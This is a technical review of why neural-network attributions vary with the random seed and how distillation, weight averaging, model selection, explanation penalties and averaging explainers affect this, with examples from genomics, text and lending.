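S/(S + V/10 + W)

For the ResNet18 gradients from earlier, S is about 0.35 when V is 1. If W were 0.2, the agreement would be 0.69 between students of the same ensemble, 0.54 between students of different ensembles, and 0.78 between two full ensembles of 10. A second laboratory that repeated the whole procedure would train its own teachers, so its student would agree with the first laboratory's student only at the 0.54 level. A full test of DEGU would therefore need several teacher ensembles, each with its own student.

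Adding teachers may not help the student much. The ensemble's accuracy levelled off at about 10 networks and the students' accuracy at about five, so the gap between them widened as the ensemble grew.

Distillation probably helps because the student has less noise to fit. Biological measurements vary from one experiment to the next, and a flexible network fits some of this variation without losing accuracy on new sequences. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, explain that the resulting roughness in the learned function can make gradients unstable even when accuracy is high. The average of 10 predictions is smoother than the raw measurements. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports that students of well-calibrated teachers have lower variance and higher accuracy, although that result concerns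 predictions rather than attributions. A penalty during training can also reduce rough attributions directly, as in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*.

### Two identical inputs again

A student trained only on an ensemble's predictions does not always learn its attributions. In the dataset with two identical inputs, the average of instances A and B is F = x₁ + x₂, with weights (1, 1). A student of F sees only inputs with x₁ = x₂ = x, for which F predicts 2x. A and B trained on these same targets, so a student with A's starting weights ends up identical to A, and one with B's starting weights ends up identical to B. Training the student to predict the ensemble's standard deviation as well does not help, because A and B agree on all these inputs, so it is always zero.

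Training the student on a single input where the copies differ would solve the problem. At (1, 0), A predicts 1.5 and B predicts 0.5, so the student's target is their average, 1. This requires w₁ = 1, and since the weights must still sum to 2, w₂ is also 1. A teacher can label any input, including (1, 0), which never occurs in the real data.

Random changes to the training inputs also work if they are large enough. If the engineer adds separate noise with variance s² to each copy and lets the teacher label the result, the difference between the student's weights no longer stays constant. With a step size of h, it is multiplied on average by 1 − 2hs² at each step. For h = 0.1, a starting difference of 1 falls to 0.006 after 100 steps if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only to 0.82 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

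In DNA, a pair of motifs that nearly always occur together is the equivalent of two copies. DEGU's standard students train on the same sequences as their teachers, which adds no new combinations of motifs. The fly data include about 400,000 training sequences, so many pairs of motifs probably appear apart in some of them. But Nagai and colleagues point out that natural genomes cover only a narrow and biased part of the possible sequences, so some pairs are likely to still occur together nearly every time.

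Zhou and colleagues also trained students on altered sequences, which the teachers labelled during training. One version changed 5% of the letters at random, which should separate linked motifs well. If each letter changes independently, a motif of eight letters stays intact with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so with two such motifs, about 45% of the altered sequences keep exactly one intact. Another version shuffled the whole sequence, which usually destroys both motifs, so it does little to separate them. A third combined mutations with deletions and moved segments.

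All three versions brought the students' predictions closer to the ensemble's on sequences unlike the training data. The main comparison of attributions used students trained without altered sequences, so it does not show whether training on altered sequences would also make attributions more stable.

Evidence from image classifiers also suggests that matching outputs may not be enough. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) distilled ResNet-152 into the smaller ResNet-34 with five settings. In all five, the student's fine-grained attributions scored worse than those of an ordinary ResNet-34, although the general area of attention carried over more easily. This study used a single teacher and a smaller student, so it does not contradict DEGU. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026), students that matched the relevant parts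 of the teacher's internal activations as well as its outputs tended to have attributions closer to the teacher's than students that matched only its outputs.

### When distillation saves computation

DEGU needs 11 training runs instead of 10 but cuts the computation for each later prediction or explanation by 90%. With 100 passes through the 402,296 fly sequences, the extra run processes about 40 million examples. Explaining one network instead of 10 saves nine gradient computations per sequence, so the savings offset the extra run after about 4.5 million gradient explanations. DeepSHAP with 100 background sequences takes roughly 100 times as much computation per explanation, so the break-even point falls to about 45,000 explanations. Distillation therefore saves computation mainly in projects such as genome-wide scans, although it can also help users who have room for only one network.

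Producing the targets also takes computation, because every teacher has to label every training input. *Ensemble distillation with stochastic teachers via online moment estimation* proposes a way to train the student without access to all the teachers' predictions.

### Why averaging weights usually fails

Averaging the instances' weights also produces one network, without further training. In a linear model, this is equivalent to averaging the outputs, so A and B give (1, 1). The equivalence does not hold for networks with hidden layers, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary.

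Suppose instance C computes

f(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)

with one hidden unit for x₁ and a second for x₂. Instance D has the same two units in the opposite order. C and D compute the same function and have the same attributions. But averaging their weights gives two identical units, each with input weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The output weights are 1 and −1 in C and −1 and 1 in D, so both average to zero. The averaged network outputs zero for every input, and its gradient is zero everywhere.

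A layer with only 10 units has 3.6 million possible orders, and nothing makes two seeds produce the same one. This helps to explain why Lion and colleagues' ResNet20 mixtures were so inaccurate. Reordering D's units to match C's before averaging would solve the problem completely in this example, but in real networks the units of two instances may correspond only partly.

Another way to keep the units aligned is to average the weights of networks that share most of their training, such as copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network or versions saved during a single run. If the shared training made these networks rely on particular features, the averaged network will rely on them too.

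### Averaging small mask networks

Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, average the parameters of networks from independent seeds despite this problem. Their method, XTab, places a small mask network in front of a classifier. For each input, the mask network outputs one weight per feature, and XTab multiplies each feature by the square of its weight before passing it to the classifier. A penalty keeps the weights low and pushes them away from intermediate values. A feature's importance score is its average mask weight over the test set.

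XTab trains the whole system several times from different seeds (10 in the main experiment) and averages the parameters of the mask networks. Uçar and Hajiramezanali tested it on artificial data with 10 features, three of which mattered, in a known order of importance. XTab ranked these three correctly in all 10 repetitions. Gradients from an ordinary network did so in five, and three neural methods designed for selecting or ranking features did so in four, three and none. The comparison favours XTab because each of its rankings draws on several networks, while each of the others draws on only one. Comparing XTab with gradients averaged over the same number of networks would have been fairer.

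The averaged mask had a higher loss than the individual masks. Moving gradually from one mask network to the average improved the ranking but made the size of the scores less accurate, mainly because useless features received more weight. Averaging also worked less well for mask networks with five hidden layers, although limiting the size of the networks' weights helped.

The method may work because each output of the mask network belongs to a fixed feature, so averaging does not mix up the outputs. The hidden units' contributions may partly cancel, leaving a mask that is nearly the same for every input. This would fit the researchers' warning that the averaged mask is biased towards globally important features when it explains a single case. XTab is therefore better suited to ranking the features of a dataset than to explaining one applicant's rejection. When features are strongly correlated,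 Uçar and Hajiramezanali recommend using XTab to select a group of features rather than to rank them.

XTab's importance scores also do not exactly explain its predictions. To recover the lost accuracy, XTab trains a final classifier that combines the averaged mask with a new mask from another seed, but it computes the scores from the averaged mask alone.

### Averaging weights within one training run

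Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers from 10 seeds and found that 40% to 60% of the most important units, such as words, differed between the trained models. They worked mainly with attention scores but saw similar patterns with gradients and LIME. If the figure is a Jaccard distance, which they use in their plots, two models share 57% to 75% of their top words.

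Their remedy needs only one training run. It updates a running average of the weights after every batch and replaces the network's weights with this average at the end of each epoch. Ordinary stochastic weight averaging, by contrast, usually starts late in training. A variant of their method updates the average only when the weights have moved further than usual.

The best-known result is a 72% reduction in the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds, not of explanations. Average accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly. The largest loss was on medical notes about diabetes, where the convolutional networks' accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

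Explanations also became more consistent. In one example, the relative entropy between the instances' attention scores fell by about 60%. This result alone would be weak evidence, because relative entropy also falls when attention spreads more evenly over the words. The lists of top words from gradients and LIME also became more similar, which is stronger evidence.

Like averaging attributions over epochs, this method cannot remove a preference that lasts throughout the run. The improvement in the text classifiers probably came from smoothing out the effect of random batches. The method may also keep the weights closer to their starting values, which would keep the instances similar because their word vectors all started from the same pretrained values.

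### Choosing one of the trained networks

The simplest option is to keep one trained network and discard the rest. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) propose two scores for choosing which one to keep. They call a network consistent if it highlights the same patterns in many DNA sequences, whether or not networks trained from other seeds agree with it. They reason that real motifs, unlike noise, recur across sequences.

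Both scores can be computed without knowing the real motifs. The first measures how much the frequencies of six-letter strings in the highest-scored 10% of positions in each sequence differ from those in the sequences as a whole. The second averages the attributions of three neighbouring positions and measures how tightly the results cluster into a few patterns.

The researchers tested the scores on artificial sequences with known motifs. They trained 390 networks and kept the 327 that were accurate enough. For each network, they divided the average attribution at the real motifs by the average of the 10 highest scores elsewhere. This ratio had no relation to accuracy, so choosing the most accurate network would not have produced the cleanest attribution maps.

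The 327 networks covered 26 combinations of architecture and training method. Across the published averages for these combinations, the ratio has a correlation of about 0.83 with the second score and about 0.38 with the first. Much of the stronger correlation comes from the difference between two activation functions in the first layer. It falls to about 0.6 among the 13 combinations with exponential units and to about 0.1 among the 13 with ReLU units. Someone choosing between seeds of one architecture cannot benefit from differences between architectures, and the averages hide any differences between seeds, so they provide little evidence that the scores would help with that choice.

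Thompson, Martín and colleagues (2025) used such a score to choose between seeds in *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation*. They trained a small network, CANYA, 100 times on more than 100,000 random protein fragments to predict which ones clump together. The score was practically unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.06), so they took the network with the highest score among the more accurate half. Training on random sequences should also remove one cause of seed instability, because such sequences have few linked features.

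Selection can remove networks with unusually noisy attributions, but it gives no basis for choosing between equally clean ones. Instances A and B are mirror images, so any score that treats the two inputs alike is the same for both. A score that rewards concentrated attributions could make the instability worse by giving higher values to weights of (2, 0) or (0, 2), whose attributions do not overlap. Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned more motifs.

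An alternative is to keep the single network whose attributions are closest to the ensemble's average. How well this works depends on how many independent directions the attributions vary in. If the variation over seeds is normal and equally large in every direction, the closest of 100 networks has a squared distance from the average about 99% smaller than a typical network's when there are two directions, but only about 11% smaller when there are 1,000. Averaging the attributions of all 100 would reduce the variance by 99% in both cases. Picking the closest network can therefore work for a model with a few features, but for images or long DNA sequences most of the seed's effect remains.

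## Does penalising explanations during training make them agree across seeds?

Distillation, weight averaging and selection all start from networks whose attributions already differ. Explanation regularisation is meant to prevent these differences by including a penalty on the network's attributions in the training loss. In experiments on DNA and text, attributions agreed more across seeds with such a penalty, but still differed considerably. The form of the penalty matters, because some penalties that look sensible would make attributions differ more across seeds.

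### The training objective and its cost

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, write the objective in a general form:

L(θ; X, y) + λ · Ω(Φ(θ, X))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the ordinary prediction loss on inputs X with correct answers y, and Φ for the attributions of the training examples. The function Ω turns these attributions into a single number, the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is also called an attribution prior because it expresses what someone expects good attributions to look like.

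Erion and colleagues tried three priors. For images, they penalised differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth maps. For gene data, they penalised squared differences between the average scores of interacting genes. For medical records, they favoured networks whose scores are concentrated on a few features.

Training with any of these penalties requires second derivatives, because the attributions are already derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, and gradient descent needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight. For example, an active ReLU unit with input weight u and output weight v contributes uvx to the output for an input x. Its input gradient is therefore uv, and the derivative of that gradient with respect to u is v. In a deep network, the software runs backpropagation once to get the attributions and then backpropagates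 through that calculation, so it has to keep the intermediate results of the first pass in memory.

Penalising explanations adds substantial computation to training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) found that penalising the input gradient made training about four times slower. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that an existing method that penalises inconsistent gradient maps increased the time for one pass through the ImageNet photographs from 2.6 to 5.4 hours, and memory use from 33.7 to 64.2 gigabytes.

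Integrated gradients would take far more computation to penalise, since each attribution requires many gradient evaluations. Erion and colleagues cite a case in which training took up to 30 times longer. They instead use expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. Each training step uses one random baseline per example and one random point on the path between the two. A single estimate is very noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of steps, so one extra gradient evaluation per step is enough.

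All of this extra computation happens during training, and afterwards there is only one network to store and run. A fair comparison with an ensemble should still count the extra training, since a penalty that makes training two to four times slower uses as much computation as training two to four ordinary instances. For the ResNet18 gradients from earlier, where single instances agree at 0.26, the averaging formula gives an agreement of 0.41 between ensembles of two and 0.58 between ensembles of four.

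### Which penalties help with two identical inputs?

In the dataset with two identical inputs, the input gradient of the model is simply (w₁, w₂), so the effect of a penalty is easy to calculate. If the average of x² is 1, a penalty on the squared scores gives the loss

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

At the minimum both derivatives are zero:

(w₁ + w₂ − 2) + λw₁ = 0

(w₁ + w₂ − 2) + λw₂ = 0

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the two weights must be equal, and putting this back into either line gives

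w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + λ)

There is only one solution, so the seed no longer matters, but the predictions are now biased. With λ = 0.1, both weights are 0.952 and sum to 1.905, which makes every prediction about 4.8% too small.

A smaller λ reduces the bias but takes longer to remove the effect of the seed. Each gradient step of size h multiplies the difference between the weights by 1 − 2hλ. With h = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.98. The predictions settle within about 20 steps, when 67% of the starting difference remains, and reducing it to 1% takes about 230 steps. With λ = 0.01, the predictions are only 0.5% too small, but the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps. Stopping training as soon as the predictions are good would therefore leave most of the instability, with or without the penalty.

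In this example, the engineer can eliminate the bias by removing the penalty once the weights agree. Further training then changes both weights by the same amount and brings them to (1, 1), where the predictions are exact. Deep networks could drift apart again without the penalty, so this method would need testing.

A similar penalty on the absolute values of the scores, λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), hardly helps. When neither weight is negative, the penalty depends only on their sum, so every split of the same total is equally good. With λ = 0.1, the best total is 1.95. Instance A, which started at (0.8, −0.2), ends at (1.465, 0.485), and B ends at (0.485, 1.465).

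Rewarding concentration makes attributions agree less across seeds. The medical prior of Erion and colleagues is lowest when one feature gets all the credit, so the best solutions are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Which one training finds depends on the seed, so two seeds can give all the credit to different features. A penalty on correlated contributions has the same weakness. In an additive network, whose output is a sum of one function per feature, a designer might penalise the size of the covariance between the two contributions. Here that is |w₁w₂|, which is also zero at (2, 0) and (0, 2).

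The gene prior works best. Given prior knowledge that the two features belong together, penalising the difference between their scores leads to (1, 1) without reducing accuracy.

| Penalty, with λ = 0.1 | Best weights | Where A and B end |
|---|---|---|
| None | any pair that sums to 2 | (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) |
| Squared scores | (0.952, 0.952) | same point |
| Absolute scores | any non-negative pair that sums to 1.95 | (1.465, 0.485) and (0.485, 1.465) |
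| Reward for concentration | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) |
| Difference between linked features | (1, 1) | same point |

The last row requires knowing which features to link. Erion and colleagues used a published network of gene interactions to predict how leukaemia cells respond to drugs. They point out that an ordinary neural network may rely on a single gene from each group of correlated genes, while the prior spreads the attribution over the group. The prior also improved the predictions, but the improvement disappeared when they replaced the real gene network with a random one, so the links have to be roughly right.

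For a researcher studying the data, the equal split in the second and last rows is a convention, because the data cannot determine whether the two copies matter equally or only one matters. The penalty makes every instance follow the same convention, which is useful for comparing results but adds no knowledge about the data.

### Penalising rapid changes along a DNA sequence

Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) ran the most thorough test across seeds in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*. They trained networks to predict where proteins bind to DNA. Proteins recognise motifs of roughly 6 to 20 letters, so attributions should rise over a whole motif and stay flat elsewhere. Ordinary networks often give high scores to isolated letters, which change from seed to seed.

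The penalty targets such isolated spikes:

1. Compute the input gradient at every position of the sequence, and smooth it slightly.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which breaks the row of scores into waves of different frequencies. Wave number i completes i cycles over the length of the sequence.
3. Divide the size of each wave by the total size of all the waves, which gives its share pᵢ.
4. Compute the penalty 1 − Σ cᵢpᵢ.

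The factor cᵢ is 1 for waves with frequencies up to a threshold T and falls gradually for faster ones. Tseng and colleagues set T by assuming that no motif is shorter than six or seven letters. A wave that repeats every seven letters completes about 143 cycles in a 1,000-letter sequence, so waves much faster than that add to the penalty.

This design avoids some problems of simpler penalties. Because the shares always add up to 1, a network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking all its gradients. The size of each wave stays the same when a motif moves along the sequence, so the penalty does not depend on the motif's position. The penalty can also be zero for a network that gives high scores to many motifs, provided the scores rise and fall smoothly.

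Tseng and colleagues used four datasets. Three record where particular proteins bind to DNA (SPI1, GATA2, and the trio Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2), and the fourth records which stretches of DNA are accessible in the K562 leukaemia cell line. For each dataset they trained binary networks, which predict whether a sequence contains a binding site or accessible region, and profile networks, which predict the experimental reading at every position. They compared 30 random initialisations with the penalty and 30 without it.

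The measure of agreement compares DeepSHAP scores for test sequences between networks, taking into account both the position and the size of the scores. It is not capped at 1, so figures are comparable only for the same dataset and type of network.

| Dataset | Binary, no penalty | Binary, penalty | Profile, no penalty | Profile, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 95.6 | 134.3 | 332.9 | 405.6 |
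| GATA2 | 105.8 | 140.5 | 369.1 | 390.5 |
| Nanog/Oct4/Sox2 | 107.0 | 129.0 | 216.7 | 246.5 |
| K562 | 121.1 | 197.5 | 210.2 | 236.0 |

Agreement rose in all eight comparisons, by 21% to 63% for binary networks and by 6% to 22% for profile networks. The smaller gains for profile networks make sense, because a reading at every position already contains a lot of information about where the motifs are. A binary label constrains the network less, and the penalty adds some of the missing constraint.

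Networks trained on 1% of the sequences also resembled networks trained on all of them more closely with the penalty than without it. For the K562 profile networks, this similarity rose from 31 to 121, which is still only half the similarity between networks trained on all the data.

### Did the DNA networks lose accuracy?

The penalised networks were slightly more accurate than networks trained without any regularisation. The best of the 30 binary networks improved by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, for example from 85.5% to 86.2% on GATA2. These networks overfit quickly, and the penalty limits this.

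On SPI1, ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, improved the predictions more than the Fourier penalty did. A conference reviewer wrote that the researchers should state this loss of predictive performance openly, and objected that they had not tried the two penalties together.

With the weight penalty, however, the attributions were noisier than with the Fourier penalty, and they matched the experimentally measured binding regions less well than those of networks with no regularisation. Penalising squared weights is equivalent to penalising squared gradients in a linear model, but not in a deep network. The main comparison covered the clarity of the attributions rather than their agreement across seeds, so the weight penalty may also have improved agreement.

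Tseng and colleagues also tested the smoothness and sparsity priors of Erion and colleagues. At first, the resulting attributions matched the binding regions as well as those from the Fourier penalty did, but the predictions were less accurate. After tuning, the networks regained most of the lost accuracy, but the advantage in the attributions shrank. Both priors probably conflict with accurate prediction because the smoothness prior penalises the edges of every motif and the sparsity prior favours networks that find as few motifs as possible. The Fourier penalty mostly avoids this conflict.

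There is one source of disagreement that the Fourier penalty cannot remove. Suppose two motifs always occur together and a network gives them attribution peaks of the same shape, with heights a and b. The size of each wave then depends on the heights only through

a² + b² + 2ab · cos(δ)

where δ depends on the frequency and on the distance between the motifs. Swapping a and b changes nothing, so heights of 1.5 and 0.5 have exactly the same penalty as 0.5 and 1.5. The penalty can remove the fine noise that varies between seeds, but a preference for one of two linked motifs remains a matter of chance. The same is true of shorter real patterns, which the penalty might suppress altogether if they fall below the assumed length.

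### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, tested a combination of penalties on language models. Their method, REGEX, fine-tunes a pretrained model with three additions to the loss:

- a penalty on the size of the input gradient;
- a penalty on how much the prediction changes under the worst small change to the input;
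- a penalty on the difference between the model's attention and its integrated gradients, both for the full text and for a copy without the lowest-scored words.

To test agreement across seeds, the researchers fine-tuned four models that differed only in their random starting parameters. For each pair of models, they compared the highest-scored 25% of words in each text using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The average over the six pairs was 0.36 without REGEX and 0.49 with it, which means that two models shared about 53% of their top words without REGEX and 66% with it.

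The improvement was uneven. One pair rose from 0.36 to 0.56 and another only from 0.44 to 0.45. The averages are rough estimates because they come from six overlapping pairs of just four models.

Li and colleagues also compared the four models with one whose final layers had received no training. Similarity to this untrained model stayed at about 0.20 with and without REGEX, which suggests that the trained models' greater similarity to each other does not come from the attribution method alone.

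The scores in this test come from attention multiplied by its gradient, and REGEX trains the attention directly. An attribution method that the loss doesn't use, such as DeepLIFT, would have given stronger evidence. The models also shared their pretrained weights, which makes agreement more likely.

Classification quality, measured by F1 score, changed little. It fell by up to 0.8 points on two of the six datasets and rose by up to 1.8 points on the other four. Training took 2.1 times as long, so the natural comparison would be with the average of two ordinary models, but Li and colleagues did not make that comparison.

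Xing, Liu and colleagues (2022) used attributions and cluster analysis in *Neural Network Decision-Making Criteria Consistency Analysis via Inputs Sensitivity*, and found that they could easily tell apart networks from different training runs. They proposed three training schemes that made the runs more consistent while overall performance stayed the same. They present these as general schemes rather than penalties on explanations, so the result mainly supports the broader idea that changing training can reduce seed instability.

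### Penalties against changes in the input

Much of the recent work on explanation regularisation aims instead to keep a single network's attributions steady when the input changes, which does not necessarily make two networks agree. Instances A and B have different gradients, but each gradient is the same for every input. Any penalty on how the gradient varies between inputs is therefore zero for both instances and leaves them unchanged.

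Jiao and colleagues train a network to rely on the same parts of an image after it is flipped or rotated. Their method divides the image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time to find the few that are enough for a confident prediction. It then flips the image and penalises the network if the corresponding regions no longer rank highest. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the overlap between the chosen regions before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. They did not compare networks from different seeds. Two such networks could both satisfy the penalty even if one relied on a dog's head in both versions of a photograph and the other relied on its tail.

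Mehrpanah and colleagues train with the largest learning rate at which training still converges, instead of adding an explicit penalty. Training with large steps cannot settle in narrow valleys of the loss, so it ends in flatter regions, and they argue that flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the inputs. They build on a result that limits the total curvature at the end of training to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5, as they did for a ResNet50, lowers this limit from 400 to 4.

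The ResNet50's gradients became much steadier under the small image change that affected them most. The measure of change, which is close to zero for identical directions and at most about 2, fell from 0.61 to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. An explicit gradient penalty did about as well (0.11 and 84%) but took four times as long. These figures come from 500 images per trained configuration, so their spread is across images, not seeds, and the theory assumes a fixed starting point. A higher learning rate could reduce seed instability, because a smoother function has fewer sudden jumps in its gradient, or increase it, because larger steps give each random batch more influence on the weights.

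Erion and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds to test their smoothness prior, but they measured accuracy on noisy images rather than agreement between attributions. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 93% to 85% because they chose a strong penalty and accepted a loss of up to 10%. A weaker penalty that reduced clean accuracy by at most 1% still modestly improved accuracy on noisy images. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also address changes to the input, but they modify only the explanation method, not the training.

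These methods could still plausibly improve agreement across seeds where they make a network smoother. REGEX includes two penalties meant to do this. Li and colleagues found that attributions did much worse on faithfulness tests without these two penalties than without the penalty on attention. They did not repeat the comparison between seeds with parts of the method removed, so it is unclear which part made the models agree.

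### Can a penalty change the explanation but not the decisions?

A penalty acts on the explanation, so training might reduce it by changing the network's gradients without changing the labels the network predicts. The theorem of Black and colleagues shows that this is possible in principle, because networks that predict the same labels can have almost any gradients.

A network can reduce a gradient penalty without changing how its decisions depend on the features. For example, dividing all of a classifier's logits by 10 changes no label but reduces a penalty on squared gradients by 99%. The prediction loss normally discourages this, because it is lower when correct answers are more confident. A more serious case is a feature that only takes the values 0 and 1. If the output is flat near both values and rises from 0 to 1 somewhere in between, the gradient is zero for every real input. The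 gradient penalty is then zero too, even though the feature decides the outcome. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would still give the feature its full score of 1 when its value is 1.

Attention is even easier to change. A layer's output is the sum of the words' vectors, weighted by their attention scores. If two words have the same vector, moving attention from one to the other changes the explanation but not the output.

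Erion and colleagues similarly argue that gradient penalties often fail to affect how a model decides. When they used their gene prior with gradients instead of expected gradients, the predictions were not significantly better than those of an ordinary network. Jiao and colleagues found more direct evidence. They tested two earlier methods that train networks to produce consistent gradient maps, and checked which image regions the networks needed for their predictions. The overlap between these regions before and after flipping the image was 0.14 and 0.13, compared with 0.14 for a network without such training.

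One reply is that a penalty cannot change input gradients or integrated gradients without changing the network's function. In the dataset with two identical inputs, the penalised model outputs 0.95 for the input (1, 0), while A outputs 1.5 and B outputs 0.5. The penalised model's explanation is therefore true to that model. But this is only weakly reassuring, because the input (1, 0) never occurs, and all three models behave almost identically on real inputs.

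Checks that do not use the penalised attribution give better evidence. Tseng and colleagues penalised gradients but used DeepSHAP to measure agreement across seeds. DeepSHAP compares the network's output for a sequence with its output for shuffled versions, so a network that had merely flattened its gradient at the training sequences would gain little on this measure. Tseng and colleagues also created artificial sequences with known motifs. The share of total attribution that fell on the motifs was 22% without the penalty and 66% with it.

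Another simulation made the overall share of the letters G and C an increasingly useful clue. Ordinary networks came to rely on it, while penalised networks largely ignored it and still recognised motifs rich in these letters. This effect of the penalty could also explain part of the gain in agreement, because when a network can use either motifs or letter frequencies, the seed may determine which it uses.

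A third check is to remove words from the text. Li and colleagues measured how well a model predicts from the highlighted words alone, on a scale where 1 is best. On film reviews, the score for DeepLIFT highlights rose from 0.42 to 0.71, while the score for randomly chosen words fell slightly. On one set of Amazon reviews, the DeepLIFT score rose from 0.21 to 0.82, but the score for random words also rose, from 0.16 to 0.52. The gain on film reviews is more convincing, because much of the Amazon gain reflects a model that predicts better when words are missing, whichever words are highlighted.

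Jiao and colleagues respond to the objection by building the penalty from the network's outputs. A region counts as important only if keeping it supports the prediction and removing it weakens the prediction. Their networks improved on such tests, but the tests search for regions in the same way as the penalty. The results were mixed when they used a gradient-based method to measure how well the maps covered the object.

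None of these checks protects against someone who chooses the penalty in order to get a particular explanation. Suppose a lender's data record an applicant's neighbourhood twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the lender penalises only the score of x₁:

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λw₁²

The single best solution is (0, 2) for any positive λ. Its predictions are exact, and every seed gives the same explanation, in which x₁ has no effect. Each real applicant gets the same decision as from instance A, where x₁ had three times the weight of x₂. Removing x₁ from an applicant's record would confirm the explanation, because the new model ignores that column. Only an auditor who knew that x₂ contained the same information would know that the neighbourhood still counts as much as before.

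## Does combining or smoothing explanation methods help?

A lender that bought its model, or cannot afford to train another, can use few of the remedies described so far, because nearly all of them involve training. It can still change how it computes the explanation by rerunning a randomised explainer, averaging several explanation methods, averaging over noisy copies of the input, or switching to a redesigned method. Each of these reduces some kind of noise, but none reliably removes the differences between two trained networks.

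### More runs or more networks?

Some explainers, such as LIME and the usual versions of SHAP, give a slightly different score on every run. Write the score of one feature in run r on instance m as

φₘᵣ = μ + aₘ + eₘᵣ

where μ is the average over all seeds and runs, aₘ is the deviation of instance m, and eₘᵣ is the sampling error of that run. Call the variance of aₘ the model variance and the variance of eₘᵣ the run variance. Averaging M instances with R runs each gives

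μ + (1/M) Σₘ aₘ + (1/MR) Σₘ Σᵣ eₘᵣ

The average contains M independent deviations and MR independent sampling errors, so its variance is

model variance/M + run variance/(MR)

More runs reduce only the second term. The table shows the standard deviation of the averaged score when one source of noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the other 0.05.

| Instances (M) | Runs per instance (R) | Mostly model noise | Mostly run noise |
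|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.101 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.019 |

A hundred explainer runs on one network barely reduce the model noise, leaving 0.100 in one column and 0.051 in the other. Ten networks with one run each leave less noise in both columns and use a tenth as many explainer runs.

Training costs much more than a run, however. If training takes c times as much computation as one run, the lowest variance for a fixed budget comes from

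R = √( c × run variance / model variance )

With c = 400, this is 10 runs per network when model noise dominates and 40 when run noise dominates.

The formula assumes that every network gets fresh random samples. If all networks share the same samples, the averaged SHAP values describe the averaged model exactly, but the networks also share part of the sampling error, and adding more networks does not remove that part. A shared set of samples should therefore be large.

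Hwang and colleagues found that neural networks varied more than tree-based models, and that sampling was the main source of noise only on the largest dataset, ACS Income (45,960 people). They attribute this sampling noise partly to a large number of features, but the dataset has only eight, half as many as German Credit. Eight features have 256 subsets, few enough to evaluate them all, so the noise probably comes mainly from the random background set of 100 people.

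Using a larger background sample, or averaging runs that use different small ones, reduces this kind of noise. When the explainer evaluates every subset of features, averaging ten runs with 100 background people each gives exactly the same scores as one run with all 1,000. Hwang and colleagues kept the background small to save computation, so they measured the noise but did not test either remedy.

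They also checked whether a lender could skip the extra runs for clear-cut cases. For predictions above 90% or below 10%, the SHAP values changed less between runs, but they were also smaller, so the top three features still often changed places.

### Averaging different methods

Averaging gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP values for the same network does not stabilise the scores of the two identical inputs. At x = 1, all three methods give instance A the scores (1.5, 0.5) and instance B (0.5, 1.5), so averaging them changes nothing. A vote between the methods would not help either, since for each instance they all rank the two inputs in the same order.

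Observational SHAP is an exception, because it gives both instances (1, 1). Averaging it with the gradient and integrated gradients gives (1.33, 0.67) for A and (0.67, 1.33) for B. The ranking still flips, so someone who wants agreement here would do better to use observational SHAP alone.

In real networks the methods do not respond to the seed in exactly the same way, so averaging them can help a little. Suppose each of K methods has the same variance V over seeds, and the deviations of any two methods have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

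V × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K

With ρ = 0.7, averaging ten methods reduces the variance by only 27%, and no number of methods can reduce it by more than 30%. Averaging one method over two independently trained networks reduces it by 50%.

The average can also be hard to interpret. If a lender records income in thousands of euros instead of euros, the gradient for income becomes 1,000 times larger while its SHAP value stays the same. Researchers therefore rescale the scores first. For example, *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) divides SHAP and LIME scores by their total absolute size before taking a weighted average. But even after rescaling, the methods still measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, path and way of removing features. They recommend checking this, and checking that both methods explain the same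 output, before interpreting a disagreement.

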